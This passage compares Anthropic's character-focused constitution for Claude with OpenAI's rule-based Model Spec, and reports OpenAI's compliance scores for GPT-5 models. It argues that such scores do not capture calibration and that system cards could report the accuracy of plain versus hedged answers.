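Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks that the 2026 update probably widened the difference. An outsider can easily test whether a model follows a rule such as "avoid percentages unless asked", but a model can obey that rule and still hedge in the wrong places. A model that aims to leave people with accurate beliefs could handle cases that no rule foresaw, such as the blurred label with a lookalike name. Its conduct is harder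 to check against the constitution, though, because honest models could word the same doubt differently.

Neither kind of document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). In OpenAI's own evaluations, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, and newer models had improved on honesty and transparency, among other areas.

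Such a score doesn't measure calibration. Models A and B could both follow every rule about phrasing and earn the same mark, even if only Model A's hedges would help anyone find an error. A system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, could show whether the model's hedges signal likely errors by giving the accuracy of its plain answers and its hedged ones for each kind of question.
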